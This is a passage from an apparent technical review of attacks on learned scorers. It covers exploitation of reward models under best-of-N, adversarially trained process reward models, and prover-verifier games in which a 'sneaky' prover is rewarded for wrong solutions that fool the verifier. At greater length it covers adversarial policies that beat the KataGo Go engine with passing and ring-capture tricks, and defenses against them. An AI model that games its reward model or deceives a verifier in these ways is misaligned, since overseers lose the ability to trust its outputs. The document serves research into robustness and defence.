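This method protects against the worst case, but it restrains unusual right answers as much as unusual wrong ones. Yu and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the χ² method, call it overly conservative. They say it keeps performance from falling as N grows, but for most generators and reward models it struggles to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. The method's guarantee also assumes that the scorer is accurate on average over the generator's own samples. Training the generator on the score changes those samples, so the assumption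 may no longer hold.

### Training a PRM on corrupted steps

Lightman and colleagues paid people to label the wrong solutions that their own reward model rated highest. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) replaces both the search for such failures and the labelling with a game between two models. A generator rewrites a correct step from a worked solution, and a process reward model (PRM) judges whether the rewritten step is correct.

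The generator receives +1 for a wrong step that the PRM accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the PRM catches, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM receives +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Both models have 8 billion parameters, and they take turns training for five updates each. Half of the PRM's examples are original correct steps, and half are corruptions by current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect earlier kinds of corruption.

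The corruptions became subtler with training. In one problem, the numbers on a die with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 change after the first roll. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it worked out both cases correctly but averaged their probabilities as if the cases were equally likely, which gives 1/4 instead of the correct 2/9.

Juneja and colleagues then used the PRM to guide four language models on five mathematics benchmarks, sampling at most five times per step. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest earlier PRM, but a simple average of their listed results gives 2.3 points. The gain was largest on OlympiadBench, at about 5 points. On MATH-500, the benchmark most like the training data, the new PRM was about one point worse. Five samples per step are too few to show how the PRM behaves under a large search.

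Training a 12-billion-parameter model with the PRM as the reward was a stronger test. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% when the reward was a correct final answer. Unlike the policies in the earlier reinforcement-learning tests, this one did not collapse, but it also started from much higher accuracy than the small model trained on AIME problems.

The game covers only certain kinds of failure because it uses rules to judge whether a rewritten step is wrong. A step counts as a plausible corruption only if it is between half and twice as long as the original, differs from it by a limited number of edits, and has a similar meaning. Stray symbols, long padding and sentences that merely announce a solution fooled verifiers in earlier tests, but they would fail these checks, so the PRM never trains on them here.

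Juneja and colleagues found that the finished PRM also wrongly accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as using a convergence test for alternating series on a series whose terms don't alternate. They suspect that their generator was too weak to produce such errors. In a separate comparison, enlarging the generator from 8 to 13 billion parameters improved results more than enlarging the PRM did, which fits that explanation.

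### Verifiers trained against sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained verifiers to judge whole solutions and also ran new attacks on the trained verifiers. Their main aim was to make a model's reasoning easier for people to check. One language model, the prover, solved grade-school maths problems in either a helpful or a sneaky role. In the helpful role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that did so.

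Training went in rounds:

1. Train a new verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions by the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. Train a new prover against that verifier, in both roles.
3. Add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and repeat.

No weights carry over between rounds. Only the verifier's data changes, so any gain in robustness comes from the collected attacks.

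The researchers then trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role or maximized the verifier's score. They used three reward rules and attacked verifiers from five rounds. An attack succeeded when it produced wrong solutions that scored as high as correct ones, or when training on the score alone reduced the prover's accuracy to below 20%.

Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted every attack after round 0 for up to 8,000 training steps. Those with a thousandth remained exploitable by two of the three attacks until round 4.

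The trend with size didn't hold at the extremes. Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. Verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust over successive rounds, possibly because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause in either case.

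Another version of the experiment had no roles and always trained the prover on the verifier's score. Exploitation generally took longer to begin in later rounds, but the resulting verifiers only sometimes became more robust to the other two attacks. A verifier can thus learn to resist the attack it trained on without gaining much protection against a different one.

Later verifiers also did better at best-of-N selection, more often giving a correct solution the highest score in sets with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. But each verifier judged solutions written by the helpful prover from its own round, so clearer solutions may account for some of the improvement.

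The method needs problems with known answers, and its helpful prover ended up less accurate than one trained only to get answers right. All the evidence comes from one fairly easy set of problems, and Kirchner and colleagues describe their attacks as far from complete.

### Which repairs faced a new attack

| Repair | What it needs | Test after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for unfamiliar answers | Prompts and the generator's ordinary answers | Best-of-512 with the same generator |
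| HedgeTune | Learned and true scores for many answers | Selection among answers by the same generator |
| χ² limit | A scorer with small average error on ordinary answers, and a choice of limit | Larger N |
| Adversarially trained PRM | Worked solutions and rules that recognize a wrong step | Small searches, and policies trained on the PRM's score |
| Prover-verifier game | Problems with known answers | New attackers with three reward rules |

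Only the prover-verifier experiments trained opponents specifically to fool the repaired scorer, which is a stronger test than training an ordinary policy on its score.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports another test of this weaker kind, for reward models that judge general answers. Policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters were trained using either ordinary reward models or adversarially trained ones. Those trained using the adversarially trained reward models tended to stay closer to their original behaviour, and a language model judge preferred their answers. Raising the strength of the adversarial training from medium to high did not significantly increase this preference. Every policy was also trained with a penalty for drifting from its starting point, and the judge may share some of the reward models' errors.

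Retraining is harder when no answer key or set of rules can identify the failures. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning, without human knowledge of the subject, to find answers that fool a general reward model and adds them to the model's training data. According to Juneja and colleagues, the method finds these answers through disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models. It can therefore miss errors that all the members share. Several studies cited in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* found that using an ensemble as the scorer slows exploitation but doesn't prevent it.

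A verifier that resists an 8,000-step attack may still fail against a longer or different one. In Go, newly trained adversaries beat an engine that its developers had already retrained against an earlier attack.

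## Training an opponent to beat a superhuman Go engine

Best-of-N, tree search and training on a reward model all look for candidates with a high learned score, while an attack on a game engine looks for wins against that engine. In 2022 and 2023, Wang and colleagues trained two attackers to beat KataGo. Both won nearly every game against a KataGo network that, without search, plays at about professional strength, yet a Go novice could beat either attacker.

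### The rules that matter here

Black and White place stones on the crossing points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, then takes its stones off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group that can neither make two eyes nor connect to a safe group is dead, meaning the opponent can capture it whenever necessary.

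A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computer matches need a scoring rule that involves no discussion, so Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules. These give each player one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection in a region that touches only their stones. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second.

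Suppose Black has surrounded 60 points, with one dead white stone inside. Human players would remove the stone and count all 60 points for Black. Under the computer rules, the 59 empty points touch both colours, so they count for neither player until Black captures the stone. The program automatically removes dead stones only from areas so secure that Black could pass every turn and still keep them.

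### How KataGo chooses moves and learns

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) combines the estimates from KataGo's policy head and value head. From each position in the tree, the next visit goes to the move with the highest value of

V + α · p · √N / (1 + n).

V is the average value estimate over the positions the search has already examined after that move, and p is the move's probability from the policy head. n is the number of times the search has visited the move, N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

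In an invented example with α = 1 and N = 100, move A has V = 0.60, p = 0.5 and 80 visits, so its score is 0.66. Move B has V = 0.55, p = 0.3 and 19 visits, so its score is 0.70 and it gets the next visit. Move C has V = 0.50, p = 0.001 and one visit, so its score is 0.505. The search may take a very long time to visit C again, even if C is the only good move. The engine therefore relies on its network both to choose which branches to examine and to rate what it finds there.

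KataGo also uses this search when it plays against itself (self-play), and the policy head learns to imitate the search's results. Search usually plays better than the network alone, so each round of training gives the network a better player to imitate. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that KataGo surpassed the final model of ELF OpenGo, a superhuman engine, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs), whereas ELF had needed thousands of GPUs for two weeks.

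The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained for much longer, on about 57 million games. They estimate that this took at least 15,881 GPU-days. Without search, the network plays like a weak professional or one of the hundred best players in Europe. With more than about 128 visits per move, it is stronger than any human. These strength estimates chain together results between different engines, so they assume that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones.

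### Why self-play seemed to be enough

In self-play, an engine trains by playing against a copy of itself. If one copy finds a winning trick, the other loses games to it, and training corrects the mistake. Idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. In a two-player game with one winner, no opponent can exploit either strategy. Researchers had also argued that in games like Go, cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rarer as skill rises.

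Wang and colleagues chose KataGo partly because, for these reasons, they expected it to be a hard target. They thought it would have weaknesses, since perfect play is infeasible in a game this large, but they also expected self-play to have already found the easy ones.

The proof doesn't cover practical self-play, which trains the network only on games it plays against itself. If a trap takes a hundred moves to prepare and each seems to make the position worse, neither copy of the network would build it, because both choose moves the network rates highly. The network would then never learn to avoid the trap.

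### The attack, step by step

1. **Freeze the victim.** Its network doesn't change during the attack, and the attackers use only the network's outputs.
2. **Start the adversary from a random network.** This network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40, and needs about a forty-eighth of the computation per position.
3. **Play the adversary against the victim.** Wang and colleagues call this victim-play. The adversary trains only on the turns where it is the one to move, because its purpose is to beat the victim and not to imitate it.
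4. **Use the victim's network inside the adversary's search.** Whenever the search reaches a turn that belongs to the victim, the victim's own policy head supplies the reply.
5. **Strengthen the victim in stages.** When the adversary wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of the victim, or to one that searches more.

Step 4 changes which moves the search rates highest. In a hypothetical position, the adversary can either play a sound move that gives it a 10% chance of winning or set a trap that any good player would refute. The victim's network falls into the trap 95% of the time. An ordinary search assumes a good reply, so it values the trap at zero and plays the sound move. A search that samples replies from the victim's network values the trap at 95% and plays it.

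Wang and colleagues call this method adversarial MCTS. Its main version samples each of the victim's replies directly from the victim's policy head. That is an exact model of a victim that doesn't search, but it underestimates the strength of one that does. A second version runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns. It is accurate, but it multiplies the compute needed by the victim's search budget, so a victim with 4,096 visits would require about 4,096 times as much.

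The adversary's search can mispredict the victim's moves because it uses a model of the victim that takes less compute. An expert on the team studied ten games that the adversary had lost to a victim with 1,600 visits. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the decisive group but let the victim save it. In some of these cases, its search had wrongly predicted that the victim wouldn't defend, so the adversary delayed the capture.

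The stages in step 5 are necessary because a randomly initialized network loses almost every game against a strong engine and learns little from the results. Like KataGo's network, the adversary's network also learns to predict extra targets, such as which player will own each point at the end of the game, so it learns something even from lost games.

### The pass-adversary

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the latest KataGo network playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary trained against six versions of KataGo, starting with one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training.

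The adversary secures one corner and leaves stones scattered through the much larger area that KataGo surrounds. Under the computer rules, those stones cancel most of KataGo's territory, but KataGo passes anyway. The adversary passes too, which ends the game with the adversary ahead.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of the games. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points one move before losing by 86. The adversary's value head predicted a win 98.6% of the time, close to the adversary's actual win rate of 98.8%, so a network can learn to judge these positions.

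Some observers suggested that KataGo was following human custom, since a human player might also pass there and expect to remove the dead stones. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off all of KataGo's options for human-style play. KataGo had also trained on these scoring rules at least as often as on any other set, and the network receives the rules as part of its input. KataGo did lose under the rules it was configured to use, but the loss depends on a single decision that the two sets of rules treat differently, so it is weaker evidence of a blind spot about Go itself.

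Attacks that needed no learning also beat weaker networks. The engine's network from a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random and passed when passing would win.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that KataGo could pass only when all its remaining legal moves lay inside territory it could not lose. The pass-adversary lost all 1,600 games against this version, which confirms that passing caused the defeats. The rule barely affected KataGo's strength in ordinary play. Without search, the defended engine won 456 of 1,000 games against the undefended one.

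The rule also created a new weakness. In a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whichever side plays there first loses its stones. The engine should pass, but the rule often forbids it. In one example from the paper, the undefended engine passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the defended engine plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. An adversary trained starting from an early KataGo network learned to set up such positions, and it consistently beat the defended engine but lost to the undefended one.

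### The cyclic-adversary

Wang and colleagues repeated the whole attack against the defended engine. The first 11 of the curriculum's 28 stages used successively stronger networks without search, and the rest raised the search budget of the strongest network to 131,072 visits per move. The new adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the defended engine without search, and all 1,000 against the undefended engine.

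Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary played only about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo, but each game took a lot of computation because the victim used search.

The adversary wins by capturing one very large group. In a typical game, the victim has 1,600 visits per move and plays Black:

- By move 10, the adversary has played so poorly that the victim's estimated chance of winning is above 90%.
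- From move 20, the adversary builds a small square of four stones that looks dead by normal standards. The victim surrounds it, and the surrounding stones eventually join into a ring.
- From move 74, the adversary begins to surround the ring from outside, using the stones in the middle as well. This takes more than a hundred moves.
- At move 189, the adversary closes off the last escape. Until then, the victim could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might find.

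The victim's value estimate typically stays above 99% for most of such a game and then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring. The adversary sets up rings and wins games only on boards of at least 12 × 12, because it needs room to build this trap.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the network rates ring-shaped groups as much safer than they are because it counts the same liberties several times. A Go network works out a group's safety by passing information between neighbouring points. Around a ring, that information could return to where it started without the network detecting that it had already counted those points.

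Tests on matched positions support part of this account. Wang and colleagues took a position with a ring and broke the ring by changing the colour of a single stone. This changed the score by at most one point and did not affect the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo nonetheless evaluated the two positions very differently. Inside the network, the clearest differences appeared in a few channels of the 26th layer. The ring shape therefore causes the misjudgment, but the tests don't show that double counting is the mechanism.

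After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was winning mainly by luring the victim into forming large groups that were short of liberties, whether or not they formed rings. It settled on rings at around 270 million steps. As it got better at beating the strongest KataGo network, it got worse at beating an early, much weaker one. The team's expert thinks the weak network survived because it often makes unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, some of which happen to save the ring.

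### Why the adversary isn't simply a better player

The adversaries beat KataGo but lose to people whom KataGo would beat, so the results are non-transitive. A novice on the team beat the pass-adversary overwhelmingly and won two games against the cyclic-adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Wang and colleagues also let the public play the cyclic-adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

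In its games against humans, the adversary's search assumed that its opponents would reply as KataGo does, so it may have played below its best. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have made it win much more often, because the attack transferred poorly even between versions of KataGo.

An ordinary engine gets stronger as it searches more, but against a victim with 4,096 visits, the cyclic-adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own. This also suggests that its advantage lies in one plan that its small network has learned.

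### Other engines and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic-adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman engines. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. With so few wins, the true rates could be as high as about 12% and 8%. The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it kept mispredicting its opponents' moves. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either engine.

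A person could exploit the same weakness far more reliably. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and could carry it out without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot unaffiliated with the team, which was then the strongest bot available on KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat any opponent almost every time. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against several more engines, including ELF OpenGo.

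The adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF therefore understate how widely the weakness occurs. The rates are probably low because the adversary is a small network that specialized in KataGo's replies, whereas a human player can adjust the plan to the opponent. Pelrine's wins also show that the attack is a general strategy rather than a memorized sequence of moves. People can learn it from published games, so an attacker could develop a strategy against an open engine and use it on one whose network is private.

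### An attack on an AlphaZero replica

Timbers, Bard and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022). They used it against a replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo adapts. Once one player's strategy is fixed, beating it becomes a single-player problem, and the best solution is called a best response. The fixed player's exploitability is how much a best response gains beyond what perfect play would allow.

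In Go with no draws, two perfect players who take each colour equally often would each win half their games. An attacker's win rate minus 50% is therefore a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If an attacker wins 65% of its games, the victim's exploitability is at least 15 percentage points. The cyclic adversary won every game against KataGo without search, which is consistent with the maximum of 50 points. A failed attack doesn't set an upper limit on exploitability, because a better attacker might still succeed.

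As in the KataGo attack, the attacker's search took the victim's replies from its policy head, even though the victim used 800 simulations per move. Timbers and colleagues first trained directly against two versions of AlphaZero at that setting. The attacker won about 20% of games against one version and 40% against the other. The more exploitable version was the stronger player, winning about 77% of games between the two. A developer who chose between them by head-to-head results would have picked the more vulnerable one, though a comparison of two engines can't show how general this is.

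They then trained the attacker in stages, from 1 simulation up to 800, and reported win rates of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published curves as showing win rates of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. They estimate that this victim was somewhere between the top 300 human players and slightly superhuman, so its defeat is weaker evidence about superhuman engines than KataGo's.

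Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable. But Timbers and colleagues' method also beat a reproduction of Slumbot, a strong poker program, so the problem isn't confined to Go.

### Weaknesses that developers already knew about

Go programmers had found several weak points before these attacks:

- **Ladders.** One player chases a group diagonally across the board, with only one sensible move for each side at every turn. Whether the group escapes depends on stones far away. Many engines misjudge ladders even with thousands of visits.
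- **Liberty counts.** Engines sometimes miss that a very large group is about to lose its last liberty.
- **Complicated openings.** Some opening sequences have unusual moves that a player must find to avoid falling behind.
- **Mirror Go.** One player copies the other's moves across the diagonal. This occasionally wins when no good move happens to break the symmetry.

KataGo's developer fixed the first two largely by hand, with separate code that works out ladders and counts liberties and feeds the results to the network. For the openings, he added many variations to the training data. Each repair required someone to know about the problem and how to solve it. Players and researchers had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before their adversary did. Hand-written code stopped the pass-adversary, but nobody has an equally simple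 rule for rings. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that new ring attacks still beat retrained versions of KataGo.

### What changes when the opponent does the searching

This attack involves two searches, unlike best-of-N. KataGo searches for moves its network rates highly, and the adversary's search determines the positions KataGo has to move in.

The adversary learns from actual game results rather than KataGo's score, so its estimates stay accurate, as the pass-adversary's did. Best-of-N eventually got worse at finding correct answers as optimization increased, but training an adversary has no built-in point at which more optimization makes results worse. The sneaky prover in the prover-verifier games is the closest language-model example, because its reward also depended on the ground truth.

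How often an error arises in ordinary use also matters much less for a trained adversary than for best-of-N. Suppose a type of position appears once in ten million self-play games. KataGo would have met it about six times in training, and misjudging it would have almost no effect on its results in ordinary play. But an adversary chooses half the moves in every game, so if it can steer towards the position, it can produce it almost every time.

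Developers also cannot control how much computation goes into finding an engine's errors. Someone using best-of-N can plot accuracy against N and stop near the peak, but an attacker decides how much computation to use for training. Training an opponent to exploit one of KataGo's weaknesses took 20 GPU-days, and the other took more than 2,000. Keeping the network private would make training harder, but a human who learned from published games needed no access to it.

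The engine's developers control how many visits it gets per move, but the cyclic adversary still won most of its games against victims with thousands of visits.

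## Whether deeper search protects the Go engine

More search makes KataGo harder to beat with the ring attack, but the protection grows slowly. The cyclic-adversary still won most of its games when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

### Win rate against visits

Wang and colleagues ran the same adversary, with 600 visits per move, against the undefended engine at several search budgets. The intervals in the table are calculated from the number of games.

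| Engine's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

At 4,096 visits, the adversary won 95.7% of its games against the version with the passing rule. The fall from 97% to 82% is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 82% and 72% could be due to chance, with only 50 games each. An appendix to the same paper gives 76.7% at ten million visits, which is well inside the interval.

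The two largest searches ran on 10 and 1,024 parallel threads so the games would finish in reasonable time. At a fixed number of visits, more threads tend to weaken play, so the ten-million-visit engine was probably somewhat weaker than it would have been on fewer threads. Even so, ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as many in its matches against professionals.

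*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests comparing how fast an engine's win rate rises with search against an attacker and against a copy of the engine with a fixed search budget. This comparison can be made roughly in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Wang and colleagues extrapolate that going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 points to an early KataGo network, or roughly 490 points for each tenfold increase. Against the cyclic-adversary, going from 4,096 to ten million visits improved the engine's odds from 1 in 36 to 1 in 2.6, a gain of about 460 points, or 135 for each tenfold increase. The two rates come from different networks and search budgets, but the gap between them is large.

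Giving the adversary more than about 600 visits doesn't help, but predicting the engine's replies more accurately does. The adversary lost nine of 50 games to the engine with a million visits. In five of those losses it had a winning position but let the ring escape, because its search assumed that the engine would reply without searching. When Wang and colleagues let it simulate an engine with 100 visits, it found the right move in three of the five positions, and with 100,000 simulated visits it did so in all five. Winning those five games would have raised its score from 41 to 46. Some of the engine's apparent protection at high visits therefore came from a weakness in this particular attacker.

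### Mistakes that more visits correct

Win rates can't show whether search improves the engine's judgment of rings, because an engine that searches more may also build fewer of them. Wang and colleagues therefore tested fixed positions. Their Go expert took ten games that the engine had lost with 1,600 visits per move, found the last position in each game where the engine could still have won, and checked which move it preferred with more visits. He did the same for six traps in which the capture came only three moves after the engine's last chance.

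| Visits | Winning move found, 10 positions | Winning move found, 6 three-move traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

The samples are small, and MCTS has some randomness, so one or two of these changes could be luck. The overall trend shows that search improves the engine's judgment of the same positions, whoever the opponent is. But this correction takes a lot of search. Four of the six three-move traps needed more than 100,000 visits, and one needed more than a million.

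These games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against engines with at most 256 visits. The final version trained against much deeper searches and set longer traps. In 25 of its wins against the ten-million-visit engine, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after the engine's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 wins by the earlier version. Part of that difference may be a selection effect, because a strong search escapes the shorter traps and the sample includes only the adversary's wins.

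Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games in which the engine lost with a million visits, and reran each with a billion. The engine still chose a losing move in all five.

### The engine's confidence in games it loses

KataGo's estimated chance of winning is often above 99% until one move before a ring is captured. The engine therefore has almost no signal that it should spend more time on moves where a ring is in danger.

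Wang and colleagues measured the error in the engine's win forecasts at 4,096 visits using cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual result. The penalty is 0.69 for a 50% forecast and 4.6 for a 99% forecast of a win if the engine then loses. In games that the adversary won, the engine's average penalty stayed above the self-play average for most of the game. It came close to that level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end, since play often continues after the capture has decided the game.

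In some games, the forecast swung back and forth before it settled. In one randomly chosen game, it swung between moves 248 and 272, during a ko (a fight in which the players take turns capturing a stone at the same spot). The adversary's forecasts changed more slowly and were less extreme.

### Differences at layer 26

When Wang and colleagues broke a ring by recolouring or moving one or two stones, the change inside the network was clearest at layer 26. That layer outputs 256 channels, each a grid with one number per point of the board, and two or three of them changed across the whole board.

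The same channels stood out in three pairs of positions: one built by hand, one from a human's game against KataGo, and, more faintly, one based on an adversary's game in which the ring was safe. In a control pair, where the ring was broken with or without the extra change, the two most prominent channels showed nothing unusual. A later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions also differed from the older one in these channels.

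These results link the channels to ring shapes, but they don't show what the channels compute or whether they cause the wrong estimate. Nobody reported overwriting the channels' values to see whether the estimate changed. A direct test would copy the values from the ringless position into the position with the ring and check whether the engine's confidence falls. The error may also begin earlier in the network. The retrained network gradually diverges from the older one after layer 11, and the difference becomes clear around layers 16 to 22.

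### Why search corrects the error slowly

MCTS values each move by averaging over the positions it searches after that move, using the actual result for finished games and the network's estimate for all other positions. Search can therefore correct a wrong value only when it reaches finished games or positions that the network judges correctly. In a ring attack, the network usually judges the position correctly once the capture has happened, because the captured stones are no longer on the board.

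Suppose the engine has examined 1,000 positions after a losing move. In 950 of them the ring is still on the board, and the network estimates a 99% chance of winning. In the other 50 the ring has been captured, and the estimate is 1%. The average is 94%, so the losing move still looks excellent. Further visits lower the average as the search sends more of the opponent's replies towards the capture, but a longer trap has more misjudged positions before the capture.

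The network makes the same mistake in a whole family of positions, so averaging their values does not remove the error. Averaging would work if the errors were independent, with some positions rated too high and others too low. But the network overrates rings in different parts of the board, and in one of the games that Wang and colleagues analysed, it overrated a ring with one stone missing. If a search examines a million continuations that leave the ring intact, the network gives roughly the same wrong value for each.

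The policy head can cause a further delay. Under the selection formula given earlier, with α = 1, an unvisited move gets an exploration bonus of p√N, where p is the policy head's probability for the move and N is the number of visits so far. If the move trails the leader by 0.04 without this bonus, it gets its first visit after 1,600 visits when p is 0.001, but only after 160,000, a hundred times as many, when p is 0.0001.

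*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of this delay. After the researchers added two stones that made no difference to the outcome, KataGo searched for 50 visits without finding a move that captured a large group, because its policy head had given the move too low a probability. Attacks of this kind succeeded on more than 90% of positions against networks without search and on more than 58% against engines with 50 visits. More visits generally made the attack harder. Wang and colleagues object that the positions are artificial because a real opponent can't place stones for the engine, but the results are consistent with their own findings on the effect of search.

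A small amount of search can help when the rules settle the result within a few moves. Against the pass-adversary, the true result is only two passes away. In this test, the pass-adversary won every game against KataGo without search but only 15% of games when KataGo had 8 visits, and it could not exploit the engine at 32 visits or more. Some of the drop occurred because the adversary had trained only against an engine without search. With an accurate model of the engine's search, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16.

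Rare patterns can require a lot of search even without an adversary. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem in which Black must let White capture some stones and then capture in return. The network's value estimates were badly wrong for some positions, perhaps because such patterns are rare in the training games. Two solvers, programs that search until they prove the answer, examined 46,557 and 522,342 positions to solve the problem.

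### Why more search can hurt in best-of-N

In the best-of-N experiments on grade-school maths, accuracy fell once the search was large enough, whereas KataGo played better with more visits against an opponent trained to exploit it. This is probably because the extra computation does different things in the two cases.

Running MCTS for longer in Go can provide new evidence about whether the leading move is good. Most visits go to the move that currently looks best, and the search examines the opponent's strongest replies to it on board positions computed exactly from the rules. A move that the network overrates therefore gets the most checking. In best-of-N, the verifier scores each answer only once, so drawing more answers provides no further check on the current leader and may add an answer that the verifier overrates.

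A search tree alone doesn't show whether a line of reasoning is right. In the maths experiments of Cinquin and colleagues, MCTS was no more accurate than best-of-8. Extending a line of reasoning gave the same process reward model more text to score, and no rule determined whether that text was right.

Access to true outcomes doesn't guarantee that deeper search helps, either. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) constructs artificial games in which more search leads to worse moves. It proves that this happens even with perfect estimates, if every move other than the best one loses and the search spreads its visits widely enough. Deep in such a tree, good and bad branches contain nearly the same share of winning positions, so their averages no longer distinguish them. The proof requires an extreme exploration setting, but the effect also appeared in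 the paper's experiments under a wide range of conditions. Earlier research cited in the paper found the effect uncommon in real games, where neighbouring positions tend to have similar values.

The KataGo data fit the explanation based on information. More visits turned wrong moves into right ones in the same positions, short traps took fewer visits than long ones, and the passing trick stopped working almost immediately. But no experiment compared the two kinds of search with the same network, and Go and maths also differ in the number of options, which could matter. A Go player has at most 362 options on a turn, counting a pass, so a larger search can't keep adding rarer candidates for the next move. Best-of-N can keep adding rarer answers because the number of possible answers is practically unlimited.

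A direct test would use KataGo's network on the positions from the lost games and give three searches the same number of network evaluations:

1. Ordinary MCTS.
2. MCTS with a depth limit that stops every line before the adversary can capture the ring.
3. Best-of-N over short continuations sampled from the policy head, playing the first move of the continuation whose final position the value head rates highest.

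If more search helps because it provides new information, only the ordinary search should find more winning moves as its budget grows. The depth-limited search should keep choosing losing moves, and best-of-N should perform the same or worse. If the depth-limited search improves as much as the ordinary one, the benefit comes from something else, such as averaging out smaller errors in the network's estimates.

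## Retraining the Go engine and attacking it again

Extra visits help KataGo escape some ring traps, but they leave its network unchanged, so the engine has to overcome the same misjudgment in every game. Retraining tries to remove the misjudgment itself. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* covers three defenses: KataGo's own retraining on ring positions, nine rounds of training against a series of adversaries, and a new engine with a different kind of network. The research team, which included several people behind the original attack, trained new adversaries against all three. Each engine lost most of its games to at least one of these adversaries, at search budgets where it plays at least as well as top humans.

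### Why a repair needs a new attack

A retrained engine that beats the old adversary may still have most of its weaknesses. Suppose an engine misjudges 100 kinds of ring position, and the adversary always builds the same kind. Retraining on that kind could cut the adversary's win rate from 97% to zero without fixing the other 99, but the win rate would also be zero if retraining had fixed all 100. An adaptive attack can distinguish these cases because it lets the adversary look for another weakness.

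The team trained its adversaries with the staged method of the original attack, but started each one from an earlier adversary's network instead of a random one. They usually doubled the engine's visits whenever the adversary won about 75% of its games, or 90% at higher visit counts, up to a few hundred or about a thousand visits. They then measured win rates with the engine using up to 65,536 visits and the adversary always using 600.

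The team also set three standards for a robust engine. It shouldn't lose through blunders that an ordinary human player would avoid, training an adversary that beats it should take a lot of computation, and extra search should quickly correct its mistakes. Every repaired engine fails the first standard. An amateur can defend against nearly all the ring attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring.

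### KataGo's training on ring positions

Self-play almost never produces a ring attack, so KataGo's developer, David Wu, put rings into the training games. From December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games started from hand-made positions modelled on the cyclic adversary's strategy. KataGo played both sides to the end, and its value head was trained on the results. Wu added other ring shapes that online players found, and the share of these games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

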